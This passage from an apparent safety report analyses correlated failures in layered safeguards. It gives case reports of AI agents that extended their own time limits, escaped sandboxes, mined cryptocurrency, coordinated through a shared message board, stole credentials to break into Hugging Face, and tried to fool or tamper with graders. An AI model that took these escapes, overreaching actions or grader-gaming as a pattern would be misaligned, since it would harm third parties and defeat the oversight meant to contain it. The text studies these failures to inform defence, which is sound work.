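Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA researchers had published no test of independence. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, then examined 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. The evidence clearly favours Knight and Leveson on the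 narrow question of independence.

The critics were still right that diversity helps. Single versions in the experiment failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three failed as a group on about 0.004%, or about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed roughly 600 times less often than single versions. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that nobody should use the method.

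Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, now that language models have made code cheap. If one model writes all the versions, they all come from the same training, so it is even harder to assume that their failures are independent than it was when 27 students wrote the versions.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem may simply be harder, so that people go wrong in the same places without any contact. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Let θ(x) be the chance that a layer fails in situation x, and write E for the average over all situations. One layer fails with probability E[θ]. Two layers that have nothing to do with each other, but find the same situations hard, fail together with probability

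E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies. This is larger than the simple product unless every situation is equally hard. Suppose that 2 per cent of situations are hard, and each layer fails in half of those and never anywhere else. Each layer then fails 1 per cent of the time overall. But all three fail with probability 0.02 × 0.5³, which is 1 in 400. For safeguards, the hard situations are likely to be those outside A, because all the designers may have overlooked them.

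### When a safeguard adds a danger

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how Reason developed the Swiss cheese model amid intense debates among safety researchers. One of those researchers, the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues in *Normal Accidents* that safeguards make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for instance, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

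Perrow calls accidents "normal" in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, meaning that they will happen sooner or later however hard people try to prevent them. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone has time to understand it.

OpenAI's package server, a safety measure that became the agents' escape route, is a good example of the danger.

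A new layer can also hide a fault in an old one. If an inner network rule stops working while an outer rule still blocks the traffic, the operators see no problem and may count two layers when they have only one. Suppose three independent layers each fail 1 time in 100, and one has been broken for months. The chance that all three fail is then 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000. The IAEA therefore tells operators to look for the root cause of every incident, even when another level has prevented harm, and especially for faults that could affect more than one level.

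These dangers do not show that safeguards do more harm than good overall. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which proposes a different approach to system safety, calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could weaken security, partly because each new guard could become a thief's accomplice. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn describes other ways extra guards could backfire and cites some evidence of them at American plants after 2001. But Bunn argues that these concerns only show a need to think carefully about the number of guards, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

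That reply works for AI safeguards too. A designer can ask whether an added layer opens a new route. A package server does, while a monitor that only reads copies of network records opens a much narrower one.

### Layers against an agent that searches

The Swiss cheese model treats accidents as a matter of chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random and notes that the model emphasizes randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". An agent looking for a way to complete its task can try again and keep whatever progress it has made, so it does not have to wait for the holes to line up.

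Take three layers that each let 1 attempt in 100 through. An agent that has to pass all three in a single attempt needs a million attempts on average. If it can get past the first layer and then work on the second from there, it needs about 100 attempts for each:

1/p³ = 1,000,000 attempts, against 3/p = 300 attempts.

Once an agent has passed a layer, that layer no longer protects anything. Agents gain a further advantage when they share what they find. If one agent leaves a working route where others can read it, as OpenAI's agents left messages on the package server, later agents may need only one attempt.

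Detection can restore much of the lost protection. Suppose that every failed attempt has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that ends the run and erases the agent's progress. The chance of getting past one layer before an alarm is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.092,

and the chance of getting past all three is about 1 in 1,300. Operators can easily throw this protection away, though. If they restart the test after each alarm without finding out what happened, then over 1,000 runs the chance that at least one agent gets through is about 54 per cent. To be of lasting use, an alarm has to lead someone to close the route.

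Some published figures allow for repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects developers' results on prompt injection, which count an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts. Success rates fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

### Which safeguards around a model differ

*International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence in depth as multiple layers of "independent safeguards" and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. It describes AI systems that combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters and other monitors. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, says that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. The 2026 definition includes independence, but a developer still has to establish that a particular set of safeguards is independent.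 The 2026 report also notes that there is little evidence on how effective safeguards are in varied real-world use.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether methods for making models safe share weaknesses. In its hypothetical example, ten methods each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always coincide, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, which is worse than a single method that fails 1 time in 100.

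Dung and Mai then compared seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three cheap methods had nearly the same weaknesses: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They attribute the overlap to the standard training process that all three use. Methods that differ more from these tend to cost more or make the model less capable, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to combine methods that fail together.

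Six of the seven methods were vulnerable to models generalising badly, which means behaving well in training but differently in new situations. So the situations outside A may be the same for several training methods.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reason about each method rather than count failures, so their analysis cannot be used to estimate β. They also cite firmer evidence from a 2024 experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues found that three standard training methods together could fail to remove a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

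The comparison left out monitoring and other controls outside the model. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions to a layered defence because they work so differently. But layers that work differently can still depend on the same belief. The table covers a test that operators wrongly believe is offline.

| Layer | What it relies on | What happens if the test is really online |
|---|---|---|
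| Training | The model's judgement of its situation | The model may take real systems for part of the exercise |
| Instructions | An accurate description, and a model that follows it | The instructions give the model false information |
| Classifiers | Harm that is recognisable in text | Evaluators have switched them off to measure capability |
| Network rules | Settings that match what the operators believe | The connection is open |
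| Human review | A person who looks in time and recognises the problem | Reviewers have little reason to ask whether a target is real |

The table lists five layers, or four with the classifiers off, and one mistaken belief can weaken all four. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests had relied on a single layer, and laboratories have since added more layers.

Training and instructions are the most alike, because both work only if the model behaves as intended. A classifier trained on examples similar to those used for the model it guards may miss the same things. Monitors can also become less independent over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that monitoring can become unreliable when developers use the monitor's scores to optimise the system, for instance because the system's written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it is doing.

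Human review differs more, since a person can notice something that no model was trained to catch. But the report describes automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, and adds that some decisions happen too fast for people. A reviewer who assumes that the sandbox is holding will probably look less carefully. Detection also achieves little without a response. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* says that the layers of physical protection at a nuclear site are not independent, because detection and delay both need someone to respond. Similarly, monitors in an AI test are not independent if they all alert the same busy engineer.

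Network rules differ most from the layers inside the model because they work without the model's cooperation and don't require anyone to recognise harm. Their main weaknesses are human error and flawed software, so they are best paired with a layer that has different ones.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour methods with unusual weaknesses, even over methods that fail less often. A second layer that fails half the time still halves the risk if it fails independently of the first, while one that fails only 1 time in 100 adds nothing if it always fails when the first does.

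For a test that is supposed to be offline, one such layer could be a small, crude program inside the sandbox that tries to reach an outside machine before each run and cancels the run if it connects. The program might have faults, but its result would not depend on what the operators believed about the connection.

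## Case reports from 1988 to April 2026: early research systems that surprised their builders

Developers encountered situations they had not anticipated long before the breaches of 2026. Sometimes outsiders used a system in a way its developers had not considered, and sometimes the system did something nobody had asked for.

A case report can show that a failure is possible. If an agent escaped a sandbox once, a sandbox of that kind, set up that way, can fail. But the report can't show how often this happens, because hardly anyone writes up the runs in which nothing went wrong, and people tend to retell the striking cases.

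### Uses the developers had not considered

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Fortune (2016), Tay was meant to learn more about language as it chatted with more people. Within 24 hours, pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with it, and Tay was publicly posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised.

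Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes how the company prepared Tay with filters, stress tests and studies with varied groups of users. Microsoft also had encouraging experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China. That experience was a poor guide because Tay's early users included people who had organised to make it misbehave. Microsoft wrote that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". It did not elaborate, as Fortune noted, so outsiders cannot judge how easily a tester might have spotted the weakness.

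Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, but conceded in the same statement that it could not fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes. A design that depended less on prediction might have let Tay talk to strangers but not learn from them until someone had reviewed the conversations.

The scientists behind a drug-discovery model had not thought about misuse at all, as they admitted in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues. Their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used the model to propose molecules that might make good medicines, and the software lowered a molecule's score if it predicted toxicity. When a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on the misuse of new technology, the scientists tried reversing that part of the score,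 so that predicted toxicity raised it. In under six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including both known chemical weapons and new molecules.

These were predictions, and nobody made or tested the molecules. Turning a list of candidates into a weapon would also take much more work. But the case shows how a protection against accidents can help someone who wants to do harm. The toxicity score was meant to keep dangerous molecules out of medicines, and the better it was at recognising them, the more useful it became for someone trying to find them. The scientists publicised the danger and called for tighter control over access to such models.

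In February 2023 Meta tried to control access to LLaMA, a family of language models. Researchers could apply for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta tried to have copies removed and kept giving researchers access. That July it offered a successor, Llama 2, for general download.

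This failure is a weaker example of missing foresight, because Meta vetted applicants and so had presumably considered that others might want the weights. But the safeguard worked only if every recipient kept the files private, which is hard to ensure in any large group. As an illustration, if 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. Meta also could not recall weights that strangers had already copied, whereas Microsoft could switch Tay off.

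### An experiment that spread too fast

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. According to the appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and meant the program to spread without drawing attention.

Morris had foreseen that a computer might slow down if it accumulated many copies of the program, so the program checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally moved on if it did. He had also foreseen that administrators might protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the program install itself anyway one time in seven.

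Morris underestimated how often the program would check a computer for existing copies. A computer gained about one extra copy for every seven checks, so 700 checks added about 100. Each extra copy then searched for more computers, which made the checks more frequent. He had expected routine restarts to clear the copies, but they accumulated much faster than restarts removed them. Administrators noticed when their machines slowed or stopped working. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

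Morris's precaution against false answers had undone his precaution against overload. The emergency response also suffered from a common-cause failure. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but network congestion delayed it until it was too late. Afterwards, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a permanent centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies. A court convicted Morris of computer crime and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

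### Programs that evolved

Morris wrote every line of his worm, whereas researchers in digital evolution write a scoring rule and let a computer search for programs or designs that score well. The computer generates many candidates, keeps those with the highest scores, copies them with random changes and repeats this over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what such searches produced.

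One project used evolution to repair faulty software. It scored each candidate program by comparing its output with the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores, although they plainly did not work. One candidate had deleted the answer files. With nothing to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. The search produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit. The researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the scoring or banning particular behaviour.

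Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with a high mutation rate. To keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant in a separate test environment. If it copied itself faster than its parent, he removed it. Copying speeds stayed flat at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

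Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. That helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test, and if it did, it could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main environment, where there was no separate test for organisms to recognise, and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

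Some searches got past a physical restriction or found a flaw that nobody knew about. In one case, researchers disabled a robot's gripper and expected the arm only to push a box around. The search found a way to force the gripper open by striking the box, so that the gripper held the box firmly. Another search, applied to the video game Q\*bert, found a sequence of moves that triggered a bug and raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of the bug.

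These programs did not intend to deceive anyone. Their behaviour supports the premise that a search can find situations outside its designers' assumptions without malice or any understanding of what the designers wanted. It is weaker evidence about language models, which learn from human writing and receive instructions in words. However, language models share a mechanism with these programs, because the training that Saxe describes also reinforces whatever scored well.

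### The circuit that became a radio

Researchers have also evolved physical circuits. Lehman and colleagues describe one that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two tones apart. When Thompson disconnected parts that seemed to play no role, the circuit worked less well, apparently because those parts had subtle electromagnetic effects on the rest.

A few years later, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a still stranger circuit in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. His target was 25,000 cycles per second, using ten transistors and no capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. The transistors sat on a board of electronic switches, which a computer could set to connect them in different ways. The computer tried each arrangement on the real board, measured the output and scored it.

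A random arrangement of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate, so early candidates would all have scored nothing. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start. With f for the average frequency over 20 readings, m and M for the lowest and highest of those readings, T for the target, a for the strength of the output and k for a constant, the score was

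a + k × (m/M) × (T − |T − f|)

if f was above 60 cycles per second, and otherwise just a. The fraction m/M rewarded a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewarded closeness to the target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within one per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals, showed that their output was faint and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers in the laboratory rather than oscillating. They scored well because the 20 readings took two thousandths of a second in total, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time.

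A radio needs an aerial, and Layzell had not supplied one. The search used the metal tracks printed on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, as an aerial. The switches were there to connect the transistors, and nobody had counted them or the board as parts of the circuit. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a person brought a hand near.

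Layzell had anticipated one outside signal, the hum of British mains electricity at 50 cycles per second. He set the threshold at 60 so that a circuit could not score by picking up the hum. This worked, but it did not guard against radio waves from the computers. In the terms of the earlier argument, A included a laboratory with mains hum but not one with radio interference.

Other circuits relied on equipment around them. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a path for current. Some oscillators ran until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

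Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, since its programmers would have included radio waves only if they had thought them relevant. Similarly, a designer's diagram of a sandbox leaves out connections that nobody thinks of as connections. Lampson's confined program leaked data through the load it placed on a shared machine, and Layzell's circuits picked up a signal from machines that were meant only to run the experiment. Bird and Layzell add that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would lose the unconventional designs they were interested in, a loss that would usually be worth accepting for someone building a sandbox.

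### How far the anecdotes go

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Because the accounts come from the people who did the experiments, they are good evidence that the events happened, but poor evidence of how often such events happen. For example, ten stories could be every surprise from 1,000 experiments, a rate of 1 in 100, or the ten best of 100 surprises from a million experiments, a rate of 1 in 10,000.

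Selection can also hide cases. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treated a surprise as an obstacle, fixed the bug and published only the successful experiment. Companies have further reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing failures. The published cases therefore overrepresent striking ones and probably omit many ordinary ones, so it is hard to know whether they make the overall rate look too high or too low.

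Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in their field. The number and variety of the stories partly support that conclusion, but a survey of researchers, which they suggest, would be a better test. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened.

They advised researchers to adopt "an adversarial mindset", much like the one Schneier describes. They had AI safety in mind and connected their stories to reward hacking.

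### Language models that worked around their limits

One of the collection's organisers, Jeff Clune, later helped develop The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in August 2024. It used language models to propose research ideas, write and run experiment code, and draft papers about the results. When some experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept starting new copies of itself until a person intervened.

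The developers reported these problems themselves and acknowledged that the software had little sandboxing of its own. They recommended running it in a container with restricted internet access and a storage limit. The system could change its time limit without escaping from anything, because the limit was in code it had permission to edit. A limit enforced from outside the system's reach would have held. Clune had helped to collect stories about programs that got around processor limits, so someone on the team could probably have imagined this.

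A month later, OpenAI's *o1 system card* described a capture-the-flag exercise attempted by a version of o1-preview that had not had its final safety training. OpenAI had selected exercises with a working environment, but in this attempt a bug kept the target machine from starting. The model searched the network for the target and found that a misconfiguration had left open a control interface on the machine that hosted the tests. It used the interface to look for the fault in the target. When it could not repair the target, it started a new copy of it in a way that revealed the flag.

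OpenAI called this behaviour benign and comparable to ordinary troubleshooting. It said its infrastructure did not depend on the affected barrier for security and had remained secure. But it also saw elements of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful means, such as resources and access. The model had an impossible task, gained access to the host and used it to finish. Both descriptions seem right, since a helpful technician might do much the same but could cause serious trouble by doing it without permission on a customer's system.

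The incident resulted more from a broken exercise and an open interface than from the model's hacking skill. Given 12 attempts at each exercise, the finished version of o1-preview solved only about 7 per cent of the professional-level ones, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. OpenAI also noted that most of the solutions found by o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. One exercise was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough.

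In December, OpenAI (2024) reported in its card for the full o1 model that it had not observed the same reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks. This is mildly reassuring, but the newer model may not have had the same opportunity if OpenAI had repaired the test environment in the meantime.

### An alarm from outside the experiment

In OpenAI's case, a model took a shortcut to its assigned goal. A more puzzling case came from Alibaba, where researchers were training an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) says they ran each task in its own sandbox, with its own restrictions on network access, so that if an agent crashed or misbehaved, the damage would stay there.

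Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers that were training an AI agent, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, so the researchers compared the alarm times with their records of the agent. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed it issuing the commands responsible.

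In one instance, the agent opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone at that address reach the server despite its filters on incoming traffic. The agent also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the tasks did not require them.

The matching times and logs are strong evidence that the agent issued the commands. The explanation for its behaviour is less convincing. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, but mining cryptocurrency would not obviously help an agent finish a programming task. The agent may instead have been repeating patterns from code it had seen, though the published evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

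The firewall that gave the first warning is a good example of an independent layer. It monitored network traffic and did not depend on the researchers' beliefs about the agent or on the measurements they used to track its training. Without it, they might have continued for some time with an agent that scored well while also mining cryptocurrency.

The team responded mainly by changing the training data. They built tasks with hidden security traps, such as a coding job that could lead the agent to modify protected system files, and trained the agent on examples that avoided the traps. This should make such behaviour less likely, but it does not block the route that the traffic took. *Let It Flow* reports that the team trained ROME on more than a million recorded runs, but its account of the incident does not give the share of runs that involved such behaviour.

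### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a striking case and some of the missing numbers. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

In one test, a simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox and told it to try to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. The system hosting the sandbox was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model got around this restriction in several steps and gained broad internet access. The researcher learned of this from an unexpected email.

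The model had followed its instructions up to this point, but it then posted details of its exploit, without being asked, on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic describes this as an effort to demonstrate success. The incident is evidence of what the model could do under instruction, and also that it could go beyond an instruction in a way that might have helped others repeat the escape.

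Anthropic notes that the sandbox in this test was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights. The model did not show that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems, so it had not escaped the company's control. In separate tests, outside evaluators found an early version of the model highly capable of escaping sandboxes through known weaknesses and wrong settings. But in a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

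The user had asked for an escape in the sandbox test, but Anthropic also found similar behaviour in the model's training, which makes the case harder to dismiss as artificial. The company sampled several hundred thousand records of training episodes and had an older Claude model summarise them and flag concerning behaviour for researchers to check. In about 1 in 2,000 episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would give it a shortcut, using the same technique as in the sandbox test. It succeeded in about 1 in 10,000 episodes.

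In every case Anthropic observed, the model used its access only for the assigned task. The rates depend on how well the older model could recognise the behaviour, and they describe training tasks, which may differ from ordinary work. They are still much more informative than the email in the park, because they include the episodes in which nothing happened.

The card describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, meaning its behaviour best matches what its developers intend, but also as the model that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. For example, if a model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half.

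Anthropic had tried to find such problems before its staff began using the model widely. For the first time, it held a new model back from agentic work inside the company for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviour only later, by monitoring the model's use inside the company. It had some warning from the reward hacking it saw in training, but had not known how far this would carry over to real work.

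According to Anthropic, the check had not tested the model hard enough on long tasks with many steps. Its automated tester had difficulty imitating such tasks convincingly, and the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in a small number of them. Restricting access to a small group during the check had also limited the variety of situations the model encountered. This last problem is difficult to avoid, because observing a model in realistic conditions requires giving it some of the access that the check is supposed to justify.

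Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times, added tests for reckless behaviour and planned to run more of its future checks in the software its agents actually use. It also urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in its own use, nearly all with earlier versions. It saw nothing as severe from the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings.

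## Case report: OpenAI's agents break out and reach Hugging Face (May to July 2026)

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to escape, whereas a simulated user had told Mythos Preview to do so in Anthropic's sandbox test. Before the attack, agents had been using OpenAI's package server in unintended ways for about two months, and some OpenAI staff had seen them do it.

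### The environment and its assumptions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI gave every agent its own sandbox, and the only permitted route out was the internal package server. Agents on many different research jobs logged in to that server with the same credential.

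About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI never meant to release the research model. It had trained the model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, both useful in long software projects.

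OpenAI has not published a list of the assumptions behind this environment, but the design seems to have depended on at least four:

- Agents in separate sandboxes cannot talk to each other.
- The package server only delivers packages.
- Every task has a solution, so an agent can finish without looking elsewhere.
- If agents do leave their bounds, an alert will lead someone to stop the run.

The first two are sensible things to assume about ordinary software, which does not look for other uses of the server it downloads from.

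### Notes left for other agents

The oldest file OpenAI knows its agents left on the package server dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents that were online and therefore out of its reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch the documents, and the attempt left another file behind.

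On 12 May, an agent needed a file of protein data that was not in its sandbox. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the server found such notes and began adding their own. Over time the notes became a message board. Like Lampson's covert channels, the message board required no flaw, because the credential for fetching packages also let agents write files that others could read.

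By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research job got out by a different permitted route, the central cache through which some jobs could view web pages. They found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. Working through the cache, they used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay there for further web requests. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI has no evidence that it led to that intrusion.

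Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but training continued. The research model behind most of the later attack was trained while the board and the route to the internet were open, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to it.

### An alert, an outage and a repair

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found another flaw in the package server, which let them turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. Over the next week they ran their own commands on the server and shared the results on the board.

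On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One possible explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert traced to one can seem to need no further explanation. The responders had correctly identified two of the behaviours that made the July attack possible, but the failure came in deciding what to do about them.

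The agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage late on 4 July. Responders investigating it the next day found administrator accounts that no employee had created, along with code that let the agents run commands. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt server running, with the shared credential removed and the vulnerable functions blocked. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

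The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The repair had removed the intruder's access and closed the hole, which was a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in, but the agents still had the same reasons to go back. Some of their tasks were still impossible, and they still shared one server with a connection to the outside.

### The second message board

At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are in UTC), an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt server, which had been running for less than two days. By that afternoon, agents were leaving each other messages again, now in the names of folders. METR notes that an agent could create these folders with only the permissions needed to install packages.

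The message board that the agents used most began at about 23:00, when an agent posted a request for ideas. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to exploit had no effect on the rest of the target program, and it had noticed traces of other agents' activity on the server. When another agent found the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Three hours after the first post, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

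OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used this board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from a copy of the board and from about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning. METR estimates that the records cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. They do not include agents that never found the board, so they cannot be used to count how many agents faced an impossible task and gave up.

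The agents soon divided up the work. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder joined, with a much larger budget to keep working. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also told others when to stay off a shared resource, and vetoed one another's plans. This coordination did not always work well. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead.

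Many agents also took risks from which they could gain nothing. Some looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and urged them to try experiments that might ruin those agents' chance of passing but could help everyone else. METR concludes that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent working alone probably could not have reached, but adds that the difficulty of these goals is hard to judge without further experiments.

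The board is also a rough test of Green's warning about messages that spread from agent to agent. METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for some time before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. At anywhere near that rate, a message would need only two readers to spread. The figure probably overstates the danger in other settings, because these agents ran on nearly identical models, had similar tasks and read many messages before joining. But it shows that agents can draw one another into an attack without a message specially designed to do so.

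### The intrusion

On 9 July, agents took control of a program that a customer was running on the platform of Modal, a cloud computing company. The program did not require a login, and it gave the agents a more flexible internet connection than the package server did. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise the platform itself.

The next morning, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a weakness in Hugging Face's processing software, causing a machine there to return confidential information, including credentials. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By about 16:00, one of them was running its own commands on a Hugging Face machine.

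OpenAI reports that the agents then went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data belonging to CyberGym, a hacking test similar to ExploitGym. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network and its staff messaging service. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and submitted a draft change to it, but the change never reached the live product.

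The board gave the agents the advantage that a persistent searcher has over layered defences, because once one agent found a credential, every agent could use it.

The attack then weakened sharply, and nobody has publicly explained why. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. By early that day, all 11 of the agents METR ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped. Because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together, METR suspects that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It is therefore hard to credit either company's safeguards with the whole decline, or to know how much further the agents would have gone.

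### What the agents wanted

The agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right flag for any task. They expected a check that did not exist, so they did not submit these flags.

ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. The agents had also found the published paper about the test. From this they concluded that a grader would read the record of each run to see how the agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI had not set up such a grader.

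They spent most of the following days looking for a way to deceive this imaginary grader. Some tried to replace the target with an easier one, while others tried to alter the record of their work or interfere with the scoring. An agent that had already seen its flag regarded itself as "poisoned", because the grader would presumably find the flag in its record. Such agents had little left to lose, so they were obvious candidates for the riskiest experiments. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the grader worked.

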